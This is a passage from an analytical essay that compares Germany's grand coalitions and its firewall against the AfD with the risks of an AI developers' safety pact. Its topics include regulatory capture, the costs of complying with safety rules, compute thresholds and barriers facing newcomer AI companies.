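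The AfD's history fits this pattern. Bernd Lucke, who led the party at its founding, left in 2015, followed by Frauke Petry in 2017 and Jörg Meuthen in 2022. All three complained that the party had moved too far to the right.

But established parties choose whom to isolate. Van Spanje, in *Parties beyond the pale*, examined 31 anti-immigration parties and found that size and ideology largely explain which of them become pariahs. Other parties are more likely to shun a party they don't need, and even more likely if they can show that its ideas are unacceptable. Some of the parties that moderated in government may have entered it because they were already moderating.

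Austria has tried both policies. After Jörg Haider took over the Freedom Party (FPÖ) in 1986, the Social Democrats refused to govern with it and formed grand coalitions with the conservative People's Party until 2000. In those years the FPÖ's share of the vote rose from 9.7% to 26.9%. The People's Party then brought the FPÖ into government, and its share fell to 10.0% in the 2002 election.

The FPÖ recovered, and entered government again in 2017 after winning 26.0% of the vote. That government fell over a video scandal in 2019, and the party dropped to 16.2%. In 2024 it won the most votes for the first time, with almost 29%, and the next year three other parties formed a coalition to keep it out.

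Governing hurt the FPÖ at the polls both times, but only for a few years, and it didn't permanently moderate the party. Herbert Kickl, interior minister from 2017 to 2019, led it into the 2024 election calling for "remigration", the far right's word for large-scale removal of immigrants. Including the party in government also harmed Austria. In February 2018, while Kickl ran the ministry, police raided the country's domestic intelligence agency, and a court later found most of the searches unlawful.

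Critics of grand coalitions and critics of exclusion both often cite the FPÖ's rise before 2000. Austria had a grand coalition and excluded the FPÖ throughout that period, so the figures can't show which was responsible, if either was.

### How the firewall weakened

No law requires German parties to avoid the AfD. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party, and by August 2026 nobody had applied for a ban on the AfD, according to DW's *What is the 'political firewall' against Germany's AfD?* (2026). No court had decided whether the party as a whole was hostile to democracy.

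The domestic intelligence services have classified several of the AfD's state branches, including the one in Saxony-Anhalt, as confirmed right-wing extremist. In May 2025 the federal service gave the whole party that label, but suspended it within days after the AfD went to court. The classification makes it easier for the services to watch a party, for example with informants, but doesn't prevent the party from standing for election or governing.

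The firewall therefore depends on what the other parties are willing to do. In the east, the CDU had made it harder to maintain by also ruling out cooperation with the Left. After Thuringia's election of October 2019, the AfD and the Left held 51 of the 90 seats, so the other parties could not form a majority without one of them.

On 5 February 2020, in the third ballot for premier of Thuringia, the AfD's members abandoned their own candidate and voted for Thomas Kemmerich, whose FDP had five seats. With the CDU's support as well, he won by 45 votes to 44. Merkel called the result unforgivable, and Kemmerich resigned three days later. The CDU, which had ruled out working with either the AfD or the Left, then in effect bent that rule for the Left by abstaining to let its candidate, Bodo Ramelow, return as premier.

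Merz was more closely associated with the word "firewall" than most politicians. According to DW, he told *Der Spiegel* when he became the CDU's leader, "Under my leadership, there will be a firewall against the AfD." In November 2024, after Scholz's coalition had collapsed, he proposed putting to a vote only what the SPD and Greens had already accepted, so that no majority would depend on the AfD, even by accident.

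He abandoned that idea two months later. After a rejected asylum seeker stabbed two people to death in Aschaffenburg, the CDU/CSU proposed a non-binding motion to turn asylum seekers back at the borders. It passed on 29 January 2025 by 348 votes to 345, the first time a Bundestag majority had depended on the AfD. Two days later a CDU/CSU immigration bill failed despite the AfD's support, partly because a dozen CDU/CSU members did not vote. Large crowds demonstrated against any cooperation with the AfD.

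A breach had become less politically damaging since 2020. The CDU's national leader had lost her post over the Thuringian vote, whereas Merz went on to win the election and become chancellor.

In Saxony-Anhalt's election on 6 September 2026, the AfD won 43.8% of the vote, more than twice its 2021 share, and 38 of the 41 constituencies. The CDU fell from 40 constituencies to none, according to Euractiv's *Merz' Tag der Abrechnung nach „vernichtender Niederlage“ in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026). Among voters aged 18 to 24, the CDU got 5% and the AfD 42%.

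The distribution of seats left almost no room for a government without the AfD. The AfD held 39 of the 83 seats, as many as the CDU (15), SPD (8), Greens (8) and Left (8) combined. The BSW, the party Sahra Wagenknecht founded, held the other five.

The CDU premier, Sven Schulze, had hoped for a minority government that the Left would tolerate. Three days before the election, Sepp Müller, a deputy leader of the CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag, publicly demanded that the party clearly refuse to work with the Left or the AfD. Merz attacked him for it the day after the defeat, although Müller's demand went little further than the CDU's own 2018 resolution.

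In late November two small parties abandoned the firewall within days of each other (DW, *Abstentions and realignment*, 2026). The BSW had long opposed it, and its national conference decided to abstain in a third ballot for premier, in which a simple majority would be enough. Dozens of members resigned. The FDP's leader, Wolfgang Kubicki, announced that his party would no longer maintain a firewall. The FDP has no seats in the Bundestag, so this changed no majority there, but it broke with a position the party had shared with its former coalition partners.

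Siegmund, the AfD's candidate, won on the second ballot on 8 December. He got 41 votes in the first round, one short of a majority, and 44 in the second. The CDU's Tamara Zieschang, whom the SPD and Greens also backed, got 25 and the Left's Eva von Angern nine, while five members abstained, according to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026).

The ballot was secret, but the CDU, SPD, Greens and Left had 39 members between them, and the two candidates opposing Siegmund got only 34 votes. So at least five members of those four parties either voted for him or abstained. If the BSW's five members were the ones who abstained, all five of his extra votes came from parties that had promised to keep him out.

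Deutschlandfunk's *Newsblog zur Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) recorded that members of the SPD, Left and Greens left the chamber before Siegmund took the oath. The AfD now leads the state government without a majority and, as Xinhua noted, will need votes from other groups to pass laws. Siegmund's claim that "the firewall no longer exists", reported in Inquisitr's *AfD's Ulrich Siegmund wins Saxony-Anhalt premiership with 44 votes* (2026), goes too far. The CDU threatened to expel anyone who had voted for him, which suggests that its leaders still mean to enforce the firewall, and the AfD still has no partner in Berlin.

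### Did isolation hold the AfD back or help it grow?

The main argument for isolating the AfD is that it kept the party out of government. For more than thirteen years the AfD appointed no minister in any federal or state government. In Thuringia it came first in 2024 with almost 33% of the vote, but the CDU, BSW and SPD governed without it. A state interior minister controls the police and the state's intelligence service, which in several states is monitoring the AfD. Austria's experience suggests that keeping a radical party out of such a ministry has some value, even if the party loses no votes as a result.

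This kind of exclusion works because a party without a majority needs other parties' votes to govern. AI developers have nothing equivalent to withhold from a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic could refuse to deal with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek doesn't need their consent to train a model or find customers.

Even in parliament, isolating a party gets harder as it grows. After the 2017 election the AfD had 94 of 709 seats, so a majority without it required 58% of the remaining members (355 of 615). In today's Bundestag such a majority requires 66% (316 of 478), or 76% if the Left is also excluded. In Saxony-Anhalt it would have required 95% (42 of 44), and therefore an alliance from the CDU to the Left, including the BSW.

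Critics of isolation argue that as the AfD grows, its opponents have to form broader coalitions, which agree on less and leave fewer mainstream parties in opposition. If voters react by moving to the AfD, the next coalition has to be broader still. The AfD also has no record in government to defend, whereas the FPÖ lost well over half its support within three years of taking office. The AfD has also become more radical while isolated.

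The AfD has grown unusually fast. From 2013 to 2025 it gained 16 percentage points over three federal elections, an average of more than five per election, even though it lost ground in 2021. The West European radical-right parties that Krause and colleagues studied had gained an average of between half a point and two points per election since the mid-1980s. Some of the difference is probably because the AfD was new and Germany had no large radical-right party before it.

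Exclusion clearly kept the AfD out of office for a time, but it may have either raised or lowered the party's vote. Other German parties have never treated the AfD normally, so nobody can compare its vote with and without exclusion. The refugee crisis, the pandemic and high inflation may also have affected its vote, as may the fact that the parties isolating it were often governing together and changing their own immigration policies.

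Saxony-Anhalt is the first German state where voters can judge the AfD in office. It will be a poor test because Siegmund has no majority and can blame the other parties for whatever he fails to do.

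## How shared rules can keep newcomers out

The parties that isolate the AfD refuse to work with a rival that voters have already elected. The grand coalition of 1966 planned to go further, with a new voting system that would probably have removed the FDP, then the only opposition party, from the Bundestag. Of everything German grand coalitions have attempted, this plan is the closest to what critics accuse the leading AI developers of: writing rules that weaker competitors can't survive.

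### The voting system that would have removed the FDP

The coalition had the votes to do it. As Eichhorn noted in *Die Konsensstrategien der ersten Großen Koalition* (2006), it held 468 seats to the FDP's 50, counting the members from West Berlin, and its parties supplied all eleven state premiers.

The government wanted to replace proportional representation with majority voting, starting in 1973. Under majority voting, the candidate with the most votes in a constituency takes the seat. The FDP had won 9.5% of the vote in 1965 without coming first in any constituency, so the same result would have given it no seats. For the 1969 election the government was considering a transitional rule, and the constitutional lawyer Peter Badura described two versions of it in *Machtbehauptung durch Mehrheitswahl*. One raised the threshold for winning seats from 5% to 10% of the vote. The other required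 a party to win three constituencies (some proposed five) as well as 5% of the vote. With its 1965 result, the FDP would have failed both.

The plan's chief advocate, the CDU interior minister Paul Lücke, had reasons beyond winning extra seats. According to *Zäsur im März/April 1968*, a history of the coalition's crisis that spring, he had seen the Weimar Republic collapse when he was nineteen and blamed the splintering of its democratic parties. He was alarmed that one small party could put the whole system in crisis.

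The plan also had a democratic argument behind it. Kiesinger's government declared in December 1966 that clear majorities would force the grand coalition to end, because one large party could then govern alone while the other opposed it. Minutes of the CDU's national board from January 1968, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, record that quite a few members had agreed to the coalition only because of the reform. Some of them wanted the reform so that the coalition couldn't continue after 1969.

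Badura thought the reform would make government more stable but less subject to control, because it would secure the two large parties in power and shield them from any alternative. He worried less about the fate of the FDP than about governing parties using electoral law to stay in office. Voters couldn't easily object either, because to vote against the plan in 1969 they would have had to choose one of the parties that the transitional rule might already shut out.

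The plan failed because the two partners would not have gained equally. In the early 1960s the SPD had expected majority voting to help it in the long run, since it was growing in the cities. But in January 1968 the Federal Statistical Office calculated that under the planned system the CDU/CSU would have won 294 seats in 1965 instead of 245, and the SPD 206 instead of 202. Those add up to 500, four more than the house then had, so the FDP would have won none. A pollster close to the SPD said the party had no chance under majority voting.

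Some Social Democrats had also begun to see the FDP as a future partner. The two parties largely agreed on policy towards Eastern Europe, and by early March 1968 they had discussed a possible coalition. Later that month the SPD's Nuremberg conference postponed the decision to a special conference, which the party's own leaders thought unlikely to meet. Lücke then resigned. Bruno Heck, then the CDU's general secretary, said twenty years later that his party should have got the SPD's promise in writing. In 1969 the SPD formed a government with the FDP, whose removal it had accepted three years earlier.

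Conflicting interests between the large parties saved the FDP, and AI developers have such conflicts too. Nvidia sells chips and does better with many customers than with three. Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to newcomers as well as to the leaders. A rule that removed small developers would help OpenAI and Anthropic far more than these companies, so a broad pact is probably less likely than a narrow one to adopt such a rule.

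### Raising rivals' costs

A company can weaken its competitors without banning them, by raising their costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm sells below cost until its rivals give up. Predatory pricing is expensive because the dominant firm sells more than its rivals and therefore loses more. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, because the rivals produce less and the dominant firm can raise its price or take a larger share of the market, even if nobody goes out of business. The paper gives a mandatory product standard as an example, since it may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

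In Salop and Scheffman's model, raising rivals' costs is profitable for a dominant firm if it raises the price at which the firm can sell its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. So a firm may welcome a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman cited an older analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement in American mining. The agreement raised costs for every company, but it hurt small companies more because they relied more on labour and less on machines than large ones did.

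Economists at first studied mainly costs that rise with output. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* deals with costs that a company must pay however much it sells. Much of the cost of safety testing is fixed in this way. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% for a newcomer that takes in $100 million.

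Suppose each company keeps 25 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit before compliance costs. The rule cuts the newcomer's profit from $25 million to $5 million, and its investors may decide to stop funding it. If it closes and all its customers move to the large company, the large company gains $25 million in profit. That exceeds its own $20 million compliance cost, so the exit of one small rival makes the rule profitable for the large company.

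Salop and Scheffman didn't regard every rule of this kind as harmful. They asked whether the dominant firm profits, whether its rivals suffer, and whether consumers lose. Consumers may gain despite a higher price if the standard makes the product better. Many of the people who benefit from an AI safety rule, such as patients at a hospital that avoids being hacked, aren't the AI companies' customers. A rule can therefore enrich the leading companies and still be worth having, so showing that it raises newcomers' costs isn't enough to condemn it.

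### Five ways a safety pact could exclude

The agreements signed so far don't forbid anybody to develop AI. But a pact could shut out newcomers in less direct ways:

- *Fixed testing costs.* A thorough search for dangerous abilities costs roughly the same whoever built the model. Anthropic's planned spending on evaluation averages at least $200 million a year, twice the entire revenue of the newcomer in the example.
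- *Standards written around members' methods.* The best practices that the signatories of the White House Accord agree on could affect other developers even without a new law. California already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).
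- *Control of membership.* If hospitals, banks and ministries came to buy only from members of the Frontier Model Forum, a newcomer would be stuck, because it has to deploy frontier models before it can join.
- *Limits on open weights.* A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model sounds neutral, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.
- *Refusal of access.* Members of the existing agreements sell many of the models, chips and data-centre services that newcomers rely on. They could refuse to supply a competitor, or supply it late and on worse terms.

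### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how it affected companies that supply websites with technology for tasks such as placing advertisements or counting visitors. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

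One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15%. The sites tended to keep the largest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Market concentration, which economists usually measure by adding the squares of companies' market shares, rose by 17%. In advertising, use fell by 24% and concentration rose by 25%.

No regulator told the websites to drop small suppliers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a large supplier may offer a better product or seem less legally risky. The same could happen in AI without any rule against newcomers. A bank that has to justify its choice of model might pick one from a signatory of the accord because nobody would blame it for doing so.

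The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018. Only advertising, the part of the market that regulators examined most closely, still had 6% lower use of suppliers and 6% higher concentration than before the law. Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they noticed that nobody was enforcing the law. The use of suppliers had also been growing for years, which could hide a lasting effect. This is good evidence that a general rule can concentrate a market within days, but weak evidence that the change lasts.

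### What the chemical industry's voluntary code achieved

Most of what AI developers have signed is voluntary, whereas the GDPR is a law, so a closer precedent is Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation.

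Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices. These specified what a company should organise but set no limit on its pollution, much as the four layers of control in the White House Accord set no acceptable level of risk. Members assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the first large study of the programme, the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements.

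King and Lenox followed about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by the end. Members were larger and better known than other companies, and their plants emitted more toxic chemicals than was typical for their size and type. Members' emissions relative to comparable plants also improved more slowly than those of non-members. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, a test that relies on the few that joined or left, but they still found no sign that the programme had helped.

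Companies with persistent pollution problems might have been the most eager to join, which would make Responsible Care look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, corrected for this using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They too found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and in several versions of the calculation members' plants did 7–9% worse.

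The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents either. These results are discouraging for anyone who expects outside auditors to make the White House Accord work.

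None of these studies measured whether Responsible Care put competitors out of business. It seems unlikely, since about nine in ten of the companies stayed outside and nobody punished them for it. To change its members' behaviour, a pact needs a penalty, such as a regulator's order or the loss of customers, and such penalties can usually affect outsiders too. King and Lenox pointed to the institute that American nuclear operators set up to inspect each other's plants. It has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. An AI pact backed by a regulator in this way would be more likely to improve safety than Responsible Care was, but also more dangerous to newcomers if its members wrote the standards.

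### Size thresholds in California and Europe

Legislators have tried to spare newcomers by exempting small developers or small models. California and the EU both start from the number of computing operations used in training. The last column of the table gives the rough cost of renting enough computing power to reach each limit, assuming a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

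| Rule | Applies above | Main duties | Computing cost at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ operations | documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | $140,000 |
| EU, model with systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | also notify the Commission and manage safety and security risks | $14 million |
| California, frontier developer | 10²⁶ operations | short report on each new model, incident reports | $140 million |
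| California, large frontier developer | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | $140 million |

A stated aim of SB 53 is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Amendments in the legislature raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The higher revenue limit helped newcomers, while the other two changes mostly helped large companies.

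A revenue limit protects a company while it is small. If the heavier duties above the limit cost $20 million a year, a developer with just over $500 million in revenue would spend about 4% of it on them, a hundred times the share spent by a company with $50 billion in revenue. SB 53 probably costs companies far less than $20 million, since it mainly requires them to publish documents. But a law with a similar limit and compulsory testing would let new companies start easily while making it harder for them to grow into serious rivals.

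The EU's strictest duties for AI developers don't depend on revenue, so a well-funded startup can face them before it has sold anything. The European Commission (2025) presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, and it may designate other models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source developers may be exempt from some of the basic duties, but not from those for models with systemic risk. They therefore lose the exemption around when they start to compete with the leading developers.

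Newcomers that adapt another developer's model face lighter obligations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Thresholds based on computing power also miss some strong models. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was one of the best open-weight models of its day. It used 32 billion parameters for each token (roughly, each word) and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 3% of California's.

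The exemption is good for competition as long as smaller companies' models aren't dangerous. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that these models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

### Distillation and open weights

Distillation lets a newcomer acquire some of a leader's progress cheaply. The newcomer asks the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $480,000, whereas a leading developer can spend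 hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

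Developers have reasonable grounds for blocking distillation. A company doesn't normally have to help its rivals copy its product, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Blocking distillation also slows outsiders down, which would make a pacing agreement easier to keep. But the leading developers decide who is distilling. Although they would catch more offenders if they pooled their lists of suspicious accounts, a startup wrongly accused by one developer could then lose access to all of their models.

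Makers of open-weight models have more varied interests than the debate suggests. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Amazon can pay for any testing a pact might require, and it would gain customers if a rule kept the Chinese developer Moonshot out of the American market.

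Moonshot has signed none of the four main agreements. Mistral has signed some of them but doesn't take part in the meetings of the six accord companies.

Whether all three can comply with a rule depends largely on when it applies. They can test a model before release, just as OpenAI can, and cost is the only obstacle. After release, they can't monitor or withdraw it. The Paris Call allows for this by requiring a means of shutdown only for models under the developer's control. A pact that required one for every copy of a model would in effect ban open weights, even if its members said they wanted to preserve them.

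### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its leading company, shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Amodei has been accused of this more than any other AI developer's chief executive, partly because he has asked for the most regulation. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of computing power. They would check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

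They soon did. In July the technology adviser Eric Miller argued in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only companies with deep pockets could afford independent testing, and that a startup of ten people couldn't staff a complicated compliance programme. He compared the proposal to letting the makers of brand-name drugs write the approval rules for generic ones. In August David Sacks repeated his claim that Amodei was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences, notorious for its queues.)

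Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the regulations it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending, or applied only to the most capable models.

This answers Miller's example, because a startup of ten people is very unlikely to train a model above California's limit, and a test that applies only above such a limit would not affect it otherwise. The answer is weaker for companies such as Mistral or Thinking Machines, which are much smaller than Anthropic but might want to train a model that large. Whether they would face the test depends on where the threshold is set, and Amodei's essay gives no figure.

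A second reply is that compliance costs little compared with training. This is true at the frontier, where a $20 million compliance bill would be about 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. A newcomer that can't raise billions will fail there whether or not it has to pay for safety tests.

The reply is weaker for cheaper models. A compliance cost of $20 million is about a seventh of the computing cost of a model at California's limit, and more than the whole cost of one at the EU's limit for systemic risk. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, its December 2024 model, at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. If V3 had fallen under such a rule, compliance would have cost more than three times as much as that run. The two replies therefore depend on each other, because training costs far exceed compliance costs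 only if the thresholds are high enough to exempt cheap models. A threshold that high may also exempt a cheap model that is dangerous.

Neither reply deals with delay. Sacks warned that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval. Google can sell its existing products while it waits, but a startup with a single model earns nothing from that model until the government allows its sale. A legal time limit for each review would reduce this disadvantage, but it would also give testers less time with an unfamiliar model.

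The politics of SB 53 fit the theory of capture only in part. Anthropic supported the bill, as the theory predicts. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed it unless amended. This suggests that several established companies did not see the bill as protection from competition, though they may have cared more about their own costs than about their rivals'.

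Kahn sided with Amodei and pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict regulation, even though the big chains probably find it easier to comply. The comparison is too generous, because opening a restaurant costs far less than developing a frontier model, and the AI industry has so few serious competitors that losing even one matters.

A government that wanted both safety and competition could lower newcomers' costs instead of only exempting them. SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and equitable AI, if the state provides the money. A shared testing body could similarly charge every developer the same percentage of its revenue. At 0.04%, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $20 million, while the newcomer with $100 million would pay $40,000.

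## What happens to opposition and to policy

The coalition of 1966 failed to remove the FDP from the Bundestag, but the FDP's 49 members could do little to check a government with 447. When the two strongest rivals govern together, the party that would normally lead the opposition sits in the cabinet. The partners also have to agree before they can change policy, and they often want different things.

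### An opposition too small to use its rights

The German constitution gives minorities in the Bundestag some rights that they can use without the majority's consent. A quarter of the members can force the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry, which can summon witnesses and demand documents. A quarter can also ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a law before anyone has complained of being harmed by it, a procedure called abstract judicial review. A third can make the Bundestag's president call a sitting.

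After the 2013 election, the Left and the Greens had 127 of the 631 seats but needed 158 for an inquiry or a review. The table uses election results to compare the opposition under all five grand coalitions.

| Coalition formed in | Opposition seats | Share of the Bundestag | Share without the AfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 49 of 496 | 10% | 10% |
| 2005 | 166 of 614 | 27% | 27% |
| 2013 | 127 of 631 | 20% | 20% |
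| 2018 | 310 of 709 | 44% | 30% |
| 2025 | 302 of 630 | 48% | 24% |

The last row shows a side effect of the firewall. The opposition now holds almost half the seats, but the AfD has 152 and the rest of the opposition has 150, so each side is a few votes short of the 158 needed to force an inquiry. As long as the Greens and the Left refuse to vote with the AfD, neither side can force one without help from members of the governing parties.

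In January 2014 the Left and the Greens proposed a law that would have let two opposition groups use the minority rights together, whatever their size. The governing parties rejected it and changed the Bundestag's rules of procedure instead. Under a new paragraph, 126a, 120 members could demand an inquiry and use several other rights until the end of that term. The opposition had 127 members. It also got more speaking time and a larger supplement to its funding. It still could not request abstract judicial review, because the new paragraph left the requirement for that at a quarter of the Bundestag's members.

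The Left sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) ruled against it on 3 May 2016 in case 2 BvE 4/14. The judges agreed that the constitution protects an effective opposition, which must not depend on the majority's goodwill when checking the government. They noted that the mere threat of an inquiry can make a government more willing to release information.

But the constitution gives these rights to any quarter of the members, including members of the governing parties, and never uses the word "opposition". The Court therefore held that reserving rights for opposition groups would violate the equality of all members. Lowering the requirement for everybody would have avoided that problem, but the judges thought the drafters had chosen a quarter deliberately. Grand coalitions had been possible since the first Bundestag, so the judges could not treat the situation as one the drafters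 had failed to foresee.

The court's reasoning is consistent, but its ruling left the opposition dependent on the majority's goodwill. The judges pointed out that the Bundestag can change its rules of procedure at any time and that the opposition can't enforce them before the Constitutional Court. Kuhn (2020), in *Die Effektivität parlamentarischer Opposition*, concluded that the ruling did little to clarify what an opposition is entitled to.

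The coalition mostly kept its word. In 2016 the Bundestag set up inquiries into share-trading tax fraud and diesel emissions, both at the request of the Left and the Greens. But the committee on surveillance by the American NSA showed the limits of the opposition's power. The blog I-CONnect included the committee's dispute with the government over access to documents among the major constitutional cases of 2016. The committee's two opposition members also wanted to bring the whistleblower Edward Snowden to Berlin as a witness. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that they couldn't force the committee to request this because they didn't represent a quarter of the Bundestag.

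### Opposition in the streets

In the 1960s much of the opposition moved out of parliament. Students, trade unionists and writers formed a loose movement that called itself the extra-parliamentary opposition, or APO. It mainly opposed the coalition's plan to add emergency powers to the constitution, which reminded many Germans of how Weimar's presidents had ruled by decree. The movement grew after a policeman shot and killed the student Benno Ohnesorg in June 1967. In May 1968 tens of thousands marched on Bonn, then the capital.

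On 30 May 1968 the Bundestag passed the emergency laws despite the protests, by 384 votes to 100. Social Democrats cast 53 of the no votes, slightly more than the entire FDP group could have cast. The final text was milder than the first draft of 1960, and it guaranteed citizens a right to resist anybody who tries to abolish the constitutional order. The SPD had negotiated over these laws for years, so the protests were not the only reason for the changes.

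The grand coalition probably enlarged the protest movement rather than creating it. Opponents of the emergency laws held a large congress in Frankfurt in October 1966, before the coalition existed, and students in France and the United States protested just as fiercely without one. But a German who opposed the laws in 1967 could no longer hope that the SPD would stop them. Most of the protesters eventually went into ordinary politics, many through the SPD and later the Greens, while a small number turned to terrorism.

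### Do large parties behave like a cartel?

Richard Katz and Peter Mair gave a more general reason to worry in *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy* (1995). They argued that West European parties had lost members and come to depend on public money. A party that loses an election keeps its subsidy and often some share of power, so losing matters less than it used to. Established parties therefore share an interest in preserving this arrangement, and compete mainly over who manages the state best. Katz and Mair called these cartel parties, and expected them to develop most easily in countries with generous state funding, including Germany and Austria. They also expected outsiders to win votes by campaigning against the cartel.

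Some of this happened under the first grand coalition. Its Parties Act of 1967 refunded campaign costs, but only to parties with at least 2.5% of the vote. The NPD had won 2.0% in 1965. In December 1968 the Constitutional Court struck down this threshold as too high, and parliament lowered it to 0.5%.

Herbert Kitschelt replied in *Citizens, politicians, and party cartellization* (2000) that the established parties can't keep such a cartel together. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, because any one of them can win votes by taking up a cause the others have agreed to leave alone. In his view, they also can't keep new challengers out for long, and leaders who ignore their members and voters suffer for it.

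German experience mostly supports Kitschelt. The SPD lost 76 of its 222 seats in 2009, and state subsidies did not make up for the loss. The Greens, the Left, the AfD and briefly the BSW all entered the Bundestag despite the established parties, and the AfD now receives state funding too. When the large parties tried to protect themselves by law, as with campaign money, a court could stop them. But Katz and Mair correctly predicted that the parties would try, and what kind of party would benefit from resentment against them.

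### Who criticises the developers

Rivals are useful critics of an AI company because they understand its technology and gain from exposing its faults. They still criticise each other. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertising into ChatGPT, and Altman called them dishonest. But the companies' leaders were soon agreeing about the pace of development. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined his call.

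A pact could also weaken competition over responsible practices. In November, Amodei described Anthropic's attempts to start what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledged that this works best for the company in the lead, and that a leading safety-minded company also speeds up the whole field.

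A race to the top works only if companies differ visibly. If all six signatories of the White House Accord hire the same kind of auditor, none of them can attract anyone by having one. A common standard would still do more good than the race to the top if it greatly improved the worst companies, and the accord allows companies to exceed the standard. Responsible Care gives reason for doubt, because the chemical companies in that programme improved more slowly than those outside it.

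If rival developers criticise each other less, criticism from their own staff matters more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the people building AI systems sincerely believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the danger above 10% within ten years. Hubinger stayed at the company, and Trent, a blogger who regards Anthropic's warnings as marketing, considered the exchange another example.

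A company is hard to oppose when its senior staff agree with the criticism and carry on. Coxon warned about AI in general, but he also said, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Staff don't answer that criticism by agreeing about the size of the risk.

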